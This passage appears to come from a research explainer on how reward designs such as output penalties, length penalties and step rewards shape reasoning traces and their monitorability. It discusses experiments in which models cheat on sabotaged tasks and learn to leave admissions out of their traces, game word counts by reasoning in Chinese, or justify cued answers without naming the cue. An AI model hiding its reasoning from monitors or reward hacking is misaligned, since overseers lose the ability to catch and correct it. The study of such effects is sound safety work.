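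Mind and face without reward targeting gave mixed results in the earlier experiments too. In the detector puzzle, it preserved the penalised word in some runs but not others. In 5 of the 10 terminal task runs, the phrase "ground truth" appeared more often than in the ordinary penalty runs. This is what one would expect if the conditional route was still open, although that much variation could have other causes.

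Reward targeting has a limitation that doesn't show up in these tasks, which all penalise what the output reveals. If a grader instead penalises insecure code, a developer would want training to favour traces that lead to secure designs, because the model chooses its design in the trace. Reward targeting removes that signal and leaves the model to learn security while writing the final code, when most of the decisions are already made. It therefore seems better suited to penalties on wording than on conduct.

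A separate face also requires more computation. The researchers estimate at most twice the usual amount, because a developer could run both models in parallel and use the output of whichever is supposed to be writing. In their terminal task with the judge penalty, unoptimised mind-and-face runs took 30% longer. Memory has to hold both sets of weights, and the face has to process the whole trace before it can start writing. A smaller face would reduce this overhead.

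Tomek Korbak, whose list of threats to monitorability includes this kind of pressure, replied to lukemarks and colleagues with a suggestion that needs fewer resources, which is to give one model separate vocabularies for traces and outputs. The word "verifier" would then be a different token in each, so making the output token less likely wouldn't directly affect the trace token. This would help most with penalties on particular words, because a model that learns to avoid a subject could still do so in both vocabularies.

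### Objections to the experiments

Rohin Shah, who helped propose splitting the reward into output and trace parts, liked the original research note but listed several reasons for caution. The cheat is easy and probably needs little or no reasoning. The experiment used only one cheating task, so the model could learn tricks specific to it. The researchers had sabotaged the task so that only cheating earned reward. They had also designed the penalty to cause obfuscation, using a judge that read the model's explanations but not its actual commands. Shah thought this was about as close as one can get to grading the reasoning without looking at it.

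He also doubted that the main result was very worrying. The judge's average penalty on the trace fell from about 0.32 without output training to about 0.13 with it, while the pass rate fell from about 94% to 82.6%. Rewards that cause hiding may produce less capable models, which developers would avoid, or the penalty may have reduced the bad behaviour.

Marks accepted the caveats and added a result from a run of 40,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 in the runs Shah was discussing. In the longer run, the penalty on the trace fell to 0.05, and 87% of attempts passed. That weakens the argument about capability, since more training raised the pass rate while lowering the penalty. But this was only one run, and 87% is still below the 94% that models reached without the penalty. Marks was reluctant to infer much about how competitive such rewards would be.

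Shah's other suggestion, that the bad behaviour had decreased, explains little of the result in the long training run. The task was sabotaged so that no honest solution could pass, which makes it unrealistic but also lets us infer that at least 87% of the attempts involved cheating, compared with about 94% in the unpenalised runs. That seven-point drop can't account for the trace score falling from 0.32 to 0.05.

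Shah asked how hard it had been to produce the effect, because a result that took many attempts would be fairly good news. Marks said it took very little effort. The two penalised phrases were the first the team tried. The team revised the judge's prompt a few times before the output penalty behaved sensibly, but the published results came from the first version that did. Drori and colleagues report that they didn't have to adjust the design for their later tasks. Whenever the output penalty fell and the task reward rose, the detection rate on the trace fell too.

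Korbak raised a separate problem with penalties on single words. Training may make a word less likely everywhere by changing only the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for each token. More complicated kinds of hiding can't happen that way. The judge runs partly address this problem, because no single word distinguishes an explanation that mentions the verifier's code from one that doesn't.

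The objection about easy cheats is the hardest to answer, and the researchers largely agree with it. They point out that their results don't contradict earlier work in which models failed to hide reasoning they needed for the task. Their models left out statements they didn't need to write, or wrote false ones, such as claiming to have used one method after using another. So far, experiments have shown that spillover affects what models tend to write in their reasoning. A monitor could still catch a plan too complicated for the model to carry out without writing it down, but it may miss a shortcut that takes one line.

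### Larger models and a conjecture about Claude

All of these experiments used models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. Korbak expected spillover to be weaker in larger models and in those with more reasoning training. If a small model hardly distinguishes its trace from its answer, training that changes one will also change the other. A model with a lot of reasoning training has had more opportunity to learn that the two are different kinds of writing.

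In a discussion of *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique*, Brendan Long asked Qwen3-4B to add two numbers while doing all of its thinking in Spanish. It began thinking in English. Long thought the model didn't really follow the instruction but didn't completely ignore it either. He took the fact that it didn't completely ignore it as a sign that something in its training had put pressure on its trace. One informal test can't establish that, but it suggests that the model doesn't fully separate its reasoning from its final answer.

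Evidence from large training runs is indirect. In the two large OpenAI runs that Guan and colleagues studied, output rewards had many chances to spill over into the reasoning, but monitorability stayed roughly level on average, with some declines. On science questions with hints, for example, where a model can manage with less reasoning, the traces became shorter and harder to monitor. Spillover should do the most damage on tasks like these, but a model that has learned to answer more efficiently could produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a control run that removes particular output rewards.

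Redwood Research's view is that spillover may matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading. The argument for this is mostly about scale, since nearly every attempt in a training run is rewarded based on its output. But most of those rewards may not discourage candour at all, so the number of attempts involved in each is weak evidence of which did more harm.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. His current guess is that Claude models don't strongly distinguish the space for thinking from the output. If so, rewards that make Claude's answers careful and presentable would do the same to its reasoning traces.

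He also says that the example traces Claude models learn from before RL might contribute. If some of them show a model clearly reasoning about something without writing it down, Claude models could learn the habit. He expects all of this to affect mainly what Claude chooses to write, and less so its ability to reason without writing.

The evidence on his conjecture is mixed. In the study of trace control by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed rules about its trace more often than any other model, as one might expect if it treated the trace like an answer. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules far less often than similar rules about its output, so it evidently treats the two differently, at least when it follows instructions.

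Both results concern instructions, which OpenAI uses as a practical proxy for a model's ability to make its trace harder to monitor. Neither measures spillover. Even if someone showed that Claude's traces resemble its answers, it would be unclear whether the resemblance caused spillover or resulted from it, because spillover would make them more alike.

A developer with access to the models could test Greenblatt's conjecture fairly simply by training copies of two models with the same output penalty, one whose traces read much like its answers and one whose traces are terse and untidy. If the conjecture is right, the penalised property should disappear faster from the first model's traces. Drori and colleagues have urged leading developers to run deliberate spillover experiments on their own models and to check whether their existing safety training causes spillover.

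### Finding and reducing spillover

A developer can estimate the conditional pressure before training on a new output penalty. This requires tasks where the result proves what the model did, like the terminal task with the altered answer. The developer collects a batch of attempts, sorts the traces by whether they mention the behaviour, and compares the two groups' average rewards. In the answer key example, the difference was 0.3. Rewards within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2, so with eight traces of each kind the difference has a standard error of 0.1, which would usually be small enough to detect it. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would require about 3,200 traces of each kind.

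The comparison has to use attempts at the same task. Otherwise, candid traces might receive lower rewards only because they come from harder problems. The comparison also can't detect parametric spillover, which appears only once the weights change. To look for spillover, the developer can do a short training run with reward targeting, which stops the penalty from acting directly on the trace. If traces still become less candid than in a control run without the penalty, the shared weights are the likely cause.

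During the main run, the developer can apply the output grader's check to the traces without using the result in any reward. If the check detects the behaviour less often on tasks where success requires it, but the success rate stays steady, the traces have become less informative.

As with the invented sales figure, giving the grader more evidence about the work itself is often better. A grader that checked whether the model had opened the answer key would penalise cheating equally whether or not the model admitted it. In the example, cheating would earn 0.5 either way, and an honest solution, where one exists, would earn 1. Conditional spillover would then favour traces that lead to honest work.

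The same mechanism might make traces more candid. Suppose the grader adds 0.5, instead of subtracting it, when the final message admits to using the key. Candid traces would then average 1.4 and silent ones 1.1, so training would favour candour. This prediction follows from the formula and would need testing. However, an admitted cheat would score 1.5 and an honest solution only 1, so the model would learn to cheat and confess unless the developer rewarded honest solutions more than admitted cheats.

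More training may be able to repair traces that have already been damaged. Anwar and colleagues propose an extra training stage that increases the mutual information between the trace and the output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. They tried it on three models whose traces they had deliberately degraded, and it restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped models with undamaged traces. The damage they describe includes compression of the trace and the effects of training against a monitor, which resemble the effects of spillover.

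The method may help less on the hint questions. If a model chooses option B because of a professor's hint, its trace can contain a long argument for B and never mention the hint. That trace still predicts the answer very well, so its mutual information with the output is already high, and training to increase mutual information further wouldn't necessarily restore the mention of the hint.

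## Penalties on length and cost

Developers shorten reasoning traces because every token adds to the user's wait and to the cost of the answer. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two friends who are washing cars to raise 200 dollars and have earned 83 and 91 dollars. A reasoning model used 265 tokens to work out that they need 26 more dollars. After training with a length penalty, it used 54. A service that answers ten million such questions a day would save about 2.1 billion tokens.

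Much of a typical trace seems to be unnecessary. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) found that, on coding tasks, models often write more reasoning than the solution requires. According to *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the extra tokens in longer traces go mostly to checking, not to the core of the solution. But a monitor may depend on text that isn't needed to reach the answer. A remark such as "wait, editing this test would be cheating" doesn't help the cheat work, so a reward for brevity favours traces without it.

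A length penalty applies equally to every token, rather than singling out admissions as a monitor penalty does. How strongly it discourages an admission depends on the formula.

### Three length rewards

The simplest method is a hard token limit. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, cut off each attempt after $L$ tokens and graded what was left:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens contain a correct answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

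An attempt that runs over the limit gets no reward, because it is cut off before the answer. Among attempts that fit, shorter ones get no extra reward. Hou and colleagues tightened the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average response on four maths tests fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, while accuracy barely changed, from 56.8% to 57.4%. For the much larger QwQ-32B, the average fell from 8,763 tokens to 4,494, and accuracy fell by about three points. On one competition test, its accuracy dropped sharply once its responses became shorter than a certain length.

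The limit applies only during training. Even after the final stage, the small model averaged 5,631 tokens on hard competition problems.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead put a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1000 tokens", and rewarded the model for hitting it:

$$R = c - \alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the length of the response, and $\alpha$ was 0.0003. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a right answer that takes 1,400 earns $1 - 0.0003 \times 400 = 0.88$. A right answer that takes 600 earns the same, so the model also loses reward for being too brief. Aggarwal and Welleck drew the targets at random from between 100 and 4,000 tokens, which taught a single model to work at whatever length the user requests. Another version treats the target as a maximum. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes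 using both versions on a large Korean model to make it more practical to deploy.

Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learned from a group penalty, which compares each attempt with the others at the same question. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give it as

$$R_i = c_i + \beta\,\ell_i, \qquad \lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{n_i - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

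where $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. For a right answer, the length term $\ell_i$ equals $\lambda_i$. For a wrong answer, it equals $\lambda_i$ or zero, whichever is lower, so a wrong answer can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

### The price of a 60-token admission

Suppose a model makes three attempts at a task, all of them right, and they take 400, 1,000 and 1,600 tokens. Their length terms are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Now suppose that the model adds 60 tokens to the middle attempt to admit that it copied the answer from a file. The attempt is now 1,060 tokens long, and its length term is

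$$0.5 - \frac{1060 - 400}{1600 - 400} = -0.05$$

The three attempts differ only in length, so the size of the penalty cancels out again under DeepSeek's formula for R1, and even this seemingly trivial loss changes $A$. Without the admission, the values of $A$ are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. With it, the middle attempt's value falls to −0.08, whatever the value of $\beta$.

The group penalty has less effect when one of the attempts is wrong. If the longest attempt is wrong and $\beta$ is 0.1, the same admission lowers the middle attempt's $A$ by only about 0.005, because the difference between right and wrong accounts for nearly all of the spread. The penalty therefore has the most effect on tasks where every attempt succeeds. Most of these are easy tasks, but they also include tasks on which the model always finds the same successful cheat.

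The penalty depends only on differences in length within the group, so if all three attempts contained the admission, none of them would lose anything for it. It therefore discourages admissions only when the model includes them in some attempts and not others.

When every attempt is wrong, the length terms in the example are 0, 0 and −0.5, and $A$ is +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. So on tasks the model can't yet solve, it learns only to write less. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) criticises Kimi's penalty for rewarding brevity in wrong answers, which could encourage models to pursue the length reward instead of solving the problem. This may have happened in *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write code for graphics chips. With Kimi's penalty, a 14-billion-parameter model stopped writing any reasoning after 10 training steps, and its reward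 collapsed.

The other two methods penalize the admission less. A hard limit of 4,000 tokens would not affect the reward for the 1,000-token attempt. With L1's reward and a target of 1,000 tokens, the admission's 60 tokens would lower the reward by 0.018. If the attempt had been 100 tokens short of the target without them, they would raise the reward by 0.018, because L1 rewards a model for getting closer to the target length, even if it does so by adding an admission.

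Some designs deliberately penalise length less on hard problems. Ling and colleagues gave right answers a reward of $1 + \alpha/n^{\gamma}$, where $n$ is the response's length in tokens. Under one setting, $1 + 4/\sqrt{n}$, lengthening a response from 300 to 600 tokens lowers the reward by 0.068, while going from 7,000 to 10,000 lowers it by only 0.008. Their training algorithm subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DeepSeek's formula does divide by it, so the same reward would lose this benefit whenever every attempt was right. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), which describes a small agentic model, penalised only responses that exceeded a length budget, and did so more heavily when the model usually solved the problem.

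Concentrating the length penalty on easy problems makes sense for accuracy, but it may be bad for monitoring. Jia and Mu's results suggest that models depend on their traces least when tasks are easy, so a model that leaves an admission out of its trace on an easy task would lose little accuracy. The penalty-free budget in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* looks more useful for monitoring than the adjustment for difficulty, since an admission that fits within the budget incurs no penalty.

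### Faithfulness after length training

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared all three methods on three open reasoning models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B). They trained on about 2,200 old competition maths problems, with 16 attempts per problem, and adjusted a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed. They tested L1 at budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which with the other two methods made five settings per model and 15 in all.

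NSG measures faithfulness as the share of an observer's prediction errors that the trace removes. Three other language models, acting as observers, received the model's answer to one case, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and predicted its answer to a similar case, with and without the trace from the first case. NSG was significantly lower after training in 11 of the 15 settings. On Olmo3-7B, L1 shortened the traces by about 70% and lowered NSG from 38.4% to about 21%.

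Shortening traces didn't always lower NSG. The group penalty cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, but NSG rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. The hard limit cut traces by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B without reducing NSG on either.

Most of the loss occurred because the models' answers had become less consistent. If a model gives the same answer to a question only 60% of the time, no observer can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time, however good the trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the highest NSG any observer could reach. In 8 of the 11 settings where NSG fell, the drop in this maximum accounts for more than half of the loss. Across all 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in trace length (0.46).

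Olmo3-7B's diabetes predictions show how this happens. Before training, the model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, at the 1,000-token budget, it predicted diabetes for 91% of patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half of those with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal levels. The traces still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but the predictions no longer followed it reliably. NSG on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

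Some of this inconsistency may come from a loss of ability. At the smallest budget, L1 lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a maths test from 92% to 68%, and a model that can't finish its working will guess more often. But lost ability can't explain all of it, because the group penalty made Qwen3-4B less consistent without lowering its maths accuracy.

Training also made the traces less informative for pairs where the change from the first case to the second changed the model's answer. These pairs matter most to someone who reads a trace to learn what would change a model's decision. For them, the original models' traces already made observers 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than they were without traces, and training lowered accuracy by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

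### Monitorability after length training

Monitorability was less affected. Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted cues in the prompts and had a language model judge from the trace alone whether the cue had influenced the answer. They scored monitorability with g-mean², which multiplies the monitor's success rate on influenced cases by its success rate on uninfluenced cases.

One set of tests looked for sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answer towards what the user seems to want. A prompt might combine a question about whether clean-energy tax credits are good policy with messages that reveal the user's politics. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still opened with a summary of the user's profile and connected it to the answer. Under its strict instructions, the monitor could count a case only if the trace acknowledged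 the cue and tied it to how the model shaped its answer.

The other tests used 150 medical questions, each with a sentence supporting a wrong option, such as a claim that most of the model's colleagues believed it. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less in g-mean². L1's 512-token budget was the exception, with a drop of more than 0.2 on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

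In some short traces, the model stopped mentioning the cue. One question describes a patient with rigid muscles and a high temperature after surgery. The patient needs dantrolene, but the cue is a statement that doctors usually choose cyproheptadine. The original Qwen3-8B chose cyproheptadine and named the cue as its reason. At L1's smallest budget, the model chose the same drug but justified it on clinical grounds instead. At that budget, the monitor found no use of the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, compared with 6% before training.

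In other traces, the model mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached by itself. In one, it wrote that "colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma" as the adverse effect. On Qwen3-4B, the share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. Some of this loss depends on the scoring, because the monitor was instructed not to count a cue that appears only as a final check. A monitor that flagged every mention would catch these traces, but it would also flag traces in which the model considers the cue and rejects it.

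The two sets of tests probably gave different results because the model could more easily leave out the cue in one than in the other. A wrong drug usually has some clinical argument in its favour, so the model can justify the cued answer without mentioning the cue. Advice to a particular user is hard to write without describing that user. GPT-6 Astra's traces in OpenAI's diagnosis test showed much the same pattern.

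Most of L1's loss of monitorability at 512 tokens comes from the small budget in the prompt rather than from its training. The three L1 budgets on each model use the same trained weights and differ only in the number in the prompt, and on Qwen3-4B, the 3,000-token budget kept traces close to their original length and lost little monitorability. OpenAI's models similarly became harder to monitor when it lowered their reasoning effort. A developer can undo the loss caused by a small budget by changing the prompt, whereas a hard limit or a group penalty builds the shorter traces into the model.

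### Why monitorability collapsed on the coin task

Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that an earlier study, *Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025), found no consistent effect on monitorability from penalizing the number of words. The models in that study did learn to game the reward by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that counts words by splitting text at spaces would probably count a whole sentence as one word, a loophole that counting tokens would close.

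By contrast, a length penalty made monitorability collapse in Kaufmann and colleagues' coin-flip experiment. These results can be reconciled because the experiments put pressure on different text.

On the coin task, the monitor had to recognise the computation itself. The model needed nearly all of its trace for that computation, so it could shorten the trace substantially only by changing how it wrote each step. In the sycophancy and medical tests, the monitor needed perhaps one sentence out of hundreds of tokens, and training could remove much of the rest first.

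Under Hou and colleagues' hard limit, phrases that signal hesitation or self-correction became much rarer per thousand tokens, phrases that signal checking became slightly rarer, and phrases about the core calculation became slightly more common. The shortened traces were about as predictable to another language model as the originals, which suggests that the small models hadn't switched to shorthand as the model on the coin task did. This is reassuring about legibility, but a fluent trace can still leave out a hint. Cutting hesitations may also remove places where a model would have written that a shortcut seems wrong.

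The training tasks also matter. Kaufmann and colleagues penalised length on the same task that they monitored, while Lewis-Lim and colleagues penalised it on maths problems and then tested the models on medicine and politics. The maths problems contained no biased cues, so the models never lost reward for spending tokens on acknowledging one. Their experiment therefore measures how far brevity learned on maths carries over to other subjects. A commercial developer would probably apply the penalty to its coding tasks too, including some with loopholes, where the 60-token admission would reduce the reward. The finding that monitorability mostly survives may not hold on those tasks.

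### Choosing a method and a length

A hard limit seems the safest of the three. It lowered NSG significantly on only one of the three models (Qwen3-4B, from 32.7% to 29.0%), while the group penalty did so on two, and it puts no pressure on attempts already within the limit. The group penalty shortens traces more. It cut Qwen3-8B's average trace on the maths test from 4,406 tokens to 855, compared with 1,781 for the hard limit, at the same accuracy. L1 suits a developer whose users need to control the length, provided the developer makes the smallest budgets unavailable for work where monitoring matters.

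It is harder to say how far developers can safely shorten traces. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss of monitorability on the medical questions tracked how much shorter the traces were than the original model's (a correlation of 0.68), rather than their absolute length. At L1's smallest budget, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after training with the hard limit, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Olmo3-7B's original traces were about twice as long as Qwen3-8B's on general-knowledge questions, so they had been shortened by a larger proportion.

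On those same general-knowledge questions, L1's smallest budget cut the three models' traces to between 15% and 25% of their original length, and the hard limit cut them to between 30% and 56%. But the group penalty cut them to between 19% and 24% without causing a comparable drop on the medical cues. These percentages may differ on medical questions, and 15 settings are too few to separate the effect of length from the effect of the method. Cutting traces by about half looks like a reasonable start. If they shrink to a quarter of their original length or less, a developer should assume they have lost information until tests show otherwise.

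Tightening the length limit in stages, as Hou and colleagues did, gives the developer natural points at which to check monitorability. They chose the shortest checkpoint whose accuracy on validation problems was no more than 10% below the original's in relative terms. A developer could add a monitorability floor to this rule and stop tightening when the model reaches either that floor or the accuracy floor. Otherwise, at every stage, the rule will select the checkpoint that has dropped the most text it can omit without hurting its answers, such as admissions.

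The checks should include a test like the medical one, where the model has another argument to use. A developer who ran only the sycophancy tests would have missed the largest losses in the study. Sampling each question several times will show whether answers have become less consistent. The checks should also measure how strongly the cues sway the model. After training with the group penalty, a claim about what doctors most often diagnose raised Olmo3-7B's chance of choosing the wrong option by 39 percentage points, up from 25 before training. If the monitor still catches the same share of influenced answers, it misses over 50% more of them, and g-mean² doesn't reflect that increase.

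Astra's results at matched lengths showed that length can't explain every decline in monitorability. OpenAI has not blamed a length penalty. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and it suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the risk is greatest on the kind of task where the group penalty is strongest.

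### A smaller model that thinks longer

OpenAI found that smaller models at high reasoning effort were usually easier to monitor. A developer who wants to save money could therefore either shorten a large model's traces or switch to a smaller model and leave its traces long. Measurements by Lewis-Lim and colleagues allow a rough comparison of these options. The table estimates computation per answer as the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the trace, with the original Qwen3-8B set to 100.

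| Model | Maths accuracy | Tokens per trace | Relative computation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 92% | 4,406 | 100 | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 89% | 5,497 | 62 | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, hard limit | 91% | 1,781 | 40 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, group penalty | 91% | 855 | 19 | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, hard limit | 93% | 1,061 | 12 | 29.0% |

On these figures, shortening the larger model's reasoning is a better way to save computation than using the smaller model unshortened. With the group penalty, Qwen3-8B needs less than a third of the computation of the original Qwen3-4B, is slightly more accurate and has about the same NSG. Monitorability on the medical cues is only slightly lower, at 0.83 for Qwen3-8B with the hard limit against 0.87 for the original Qwen3-4B, a small difference given the computation saved. Shortening the smaller model's reasoning as well uses the least computation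 of the options in the table.

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B differ in more than size, which weakens the comparison. Qwen3-4B is a dedicated reasoning model, while Qwen3-8B is a hybrid that can also answer without reasoning. The maths test also doesn't cover work that only the larger model can do. The table leaves out one advantage of the smaller model, which can probably do less without its trace, so a complicated plan is more likely to appear there. That could justify the extra computation if a monitor mainly looks for such plans.

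### Agentic tasks

None of this evidence covers agents carrying out long tasks with tools, where an undetected plan could do the most harm. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using SHADE-Arena, the test with hidden side tasks, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough for an evaluation. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) later studied a far larger model and found that longer agentic trajectories were generally easier to monitor. It didn't test length penalties, and no published study seems to have tested them on such agents.

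An agent has to make tool calls to finish its task but, as some of Astra's simulated attacks showed, it may not have to write anything between them, so a penalty on total length would mainly shorten the commentary. A developer whose models can handle SHADE-Arena could run agentic training with and without the length penalty, then compare how often a monitor catches the side task. Until someone has done this, it would be prudent to leave agentic environments out of the penalty, or to set a limit so generous that few successful attempts come near it.

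## Rewarding steps and style, and training on written traces

A length penalty makes traces shorter but doesn't specify which words to drop. Developers also shape the content and style of traces on purpose, by rewarding sound steps or using a single language, and by training models on examples of good reasoning. Some researchers have gone further and trained models to be easier to monitor.

### Scoring each step

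Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while process supervision scores each step. Suppose a model has to write 16/64 as a decimal and makes three attempts. In the first, it divides top and bottom by 16 to get 1/4, then writes 0.25. In the second, it crosses out the two sixes, which is invalid but happens to leave 1/4, and also writes 0.25. In the third, it reduces the fraction correctly but then writes 0.4.

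A step grader estimates the probability that each step is valid. Multiplying these estimates is a common way to get a single score.

| Attempt | Answer | Outcome reward | Step scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Crosses out the sixes | 0.25 | 1 | 0.05, 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Divides by 16, then slips | 0.4 | 0 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.02 |

The outcome reward is the same for both right answers, so it reinforces crossing out digits, a method that fails on almost every other fraction. The step scores distinguish the two solutions and also show where the error occurred in the attempt that reached a wrong answer.

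How a developer combines the scores also creates pressure. If the grader averages them, the attempt that crosses out the sixes gets 0.52, and the model can raise that to 0.90 by adding eight trivial but valid steps. Multiplying the scores removes the reward for padding but in effect penalizes length, because every extra step with a score below 1 lowers the product. Thirty careful checks at 0.99 each would multiply it by 0.74.

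Two studies of maths problems made the idea prominent. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on outcomes with feedback on steps in school maths. Feedback on outcomes produced about as many right answers with less labelling, but getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the steps of solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on those labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on outcomes.

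Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Their result therefore shows that step scores are informative when no model is being trained on them, but it provides little evidence about how such training affects traces.

### The case for step rewards and the case against

Korbak and colleagues suggest that process supervision could benefit safety in two ways. First, it could make a model reason more safely. If a model loses reward for a step in which it considers misleading a customer, it may learn to look for an honest option instead, which would change its actions as well as its trace. Second, it could allow supervision of tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. A forest management plan may take thirty years to show results, but a forester can judge whether each step of the argument for it is sound.

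Both benefits depend on the model using its written steps to reach the answer. Critics worry that the model will instead learn to write steps that the grader scores highly. A model that can reduce 16/64 without writing anything down can get the answer by another method, then write "divide by 16" and score 0.97. It can't do this on a hard problem, which is why Kaufmann and colleagues classed step rewards as aligned. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks and misbehaviour that are easy enough to carry out without written steps.

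In their preprint on R1, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek reported that they tried step-level reward models and gave up on them for practical reasons. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and they expected a learned step grader to lead to reward hacking.

Traces can also contain sentences that aren't reasoning steps, such as "I'm not sure I'm allowed to edit this file." A step grader that checks for valid inferences may ignore such a sentence or mark it down as irrelevant, depending on its instructions. As with any other grader, a developer can test whether it penalises candour by adding or removing these sentences and comparing the scores.

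Korbak and colleagues write that developers might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if process supervision dramatically improved a model's alignment. They call it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of process supervision could improve alignment that much with so little loss, and they warn that a firm commitment to keep traces exactly as they are could rule out such methods.

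This seems right in principle, but the trade is hard to verify. Traces with no bad intentions are part of the usual evidence that a model is well aligned, and a step reward trains the model to write such traces. To claim the large gain, a developer would have to show it in the model's behaviour, on tasks where the outcome reveals what the model did.

### Language and readability

DeepSeek's language reward for R1 is one of the simplest possible style rewards. It is the share of the trace's words that are in the target language, and DeepSeek added it to the rest of the reward. If a right answer earns 1 and the target language is English, a trace with 950 English words out of 1,000 brings the total to 1.95, and an all-English trace brings it to 2. The reward doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it gives the model no reason to hide anything. DeepSeek reported a slight loss of performance,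 which seems worth accepting for a developer whose monitors and auditors work in English.

Rewarding general readability is riskier when a language model is the judge. Doubts, false starts and changes of mind make a trace messier, so a judge asked whether a trace is clear and well organised may penalise them, and any admissions they contain, even if nobody intended that. The safest design is a narrow rule that a program can check, because the developer can tell in advance what it will penalise.

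Even narrow rules for selecting traces can have side effects. When DeepSeek chose traces for a later round of training, it discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Discarding traces with code blocks is probably harmless for maths problems, but on a coding task the model might use a code block to draft a line that disables a test, and the filter would then remove the clearest evidence of cheating.

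### What open-weight developers disclose

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often publish their training recipes in some detail. The table covers six models from 2025.

| Model | Influence on the trace that the developer describes | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Readability filters, a language reward and a harmlessness grader that reads the trace | Whether the model that judged some training examples saw their traces |
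| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Filters on example traces for guesswork, incomprehensible text and reasoning that contradicts the answer | Whether graders in the last stage read traces |
| MiniMax-M1 | Reward models whose preference for long reasoning needed repeated correction | How much the content of the trace affected the score |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | Separate models for reasoning, chat and agent work, later distilled into one | What pressure each of the three received |
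| Llama Nemotron (Nvidia) | Long example traces, then rewards for accuracy and format | Whether the preference grader read traces |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | A harsh length penalty | Whether the preference grader read traces |

DeepSeek's disclosure is the clearest, and the paper by Guo and colleagues confirms it. MiniMax's account suggests heavy pressure from a reward model, but a preference for long responses doesn't by itself prove that the reward model penalised or rewarded particular content. The other developers give too little detail to show whether they put a great deal of pressure on traces or none, so it would be unfair to conclude that DeepSeek and MiniMax applied more.

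Most of these recipes put preference training after reasoning training. If the preference grader reads traces, preference training can therefore change reasoning that an earlier stage had left alone, and no later stage reverses the change.

Alibaba's filters for Qwen3 show how sensible quality rules can both help and hinder monitoring. Removing traces that contradict the final answer should help a monitor, since it teaches the model to keep its reasoning consistent with its answer. The rule against guesswork is more doubtful, because it removes traces in which the model admits guessing the right answer but may well keep those in which it guesses correctly and writes a confident argument. The remaining examples could teach the next model to guess less, or to guess just as often without admitting it.

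GLM-4.5 raises a problem for testing, because when a developer trains its maths and agent models separately, their reasoning habits may differ even after distillation. A good monitorability score on maths questions is then weak evidence about the traces the model writes when it operates a computer.

### Learning from example traces

Before RL, most of these developers fine-tuned their models on written traces, a stage often called a cold start. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each word in a trace, given the words before it. The model learns the method of reasoning and the style, including how often to express doubt and what to leave out. This stage uses no grader, so an audit of the graders' inputs would not reveal its influence.

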